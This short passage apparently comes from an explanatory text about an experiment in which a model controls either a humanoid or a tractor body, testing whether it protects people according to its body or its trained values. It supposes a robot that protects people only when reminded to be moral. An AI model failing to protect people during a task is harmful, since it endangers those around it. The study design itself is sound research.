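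If the model favoured bodies like its own, it would protect people more often when controlling the humanoid than the tractor. If it mainly followed values learned in training, it would protect people about equally often whichever body it controlled. The researchers could then repeat the test with different instructions, because a robot that protects people only when reminded to be moral would be dangerous in any body.
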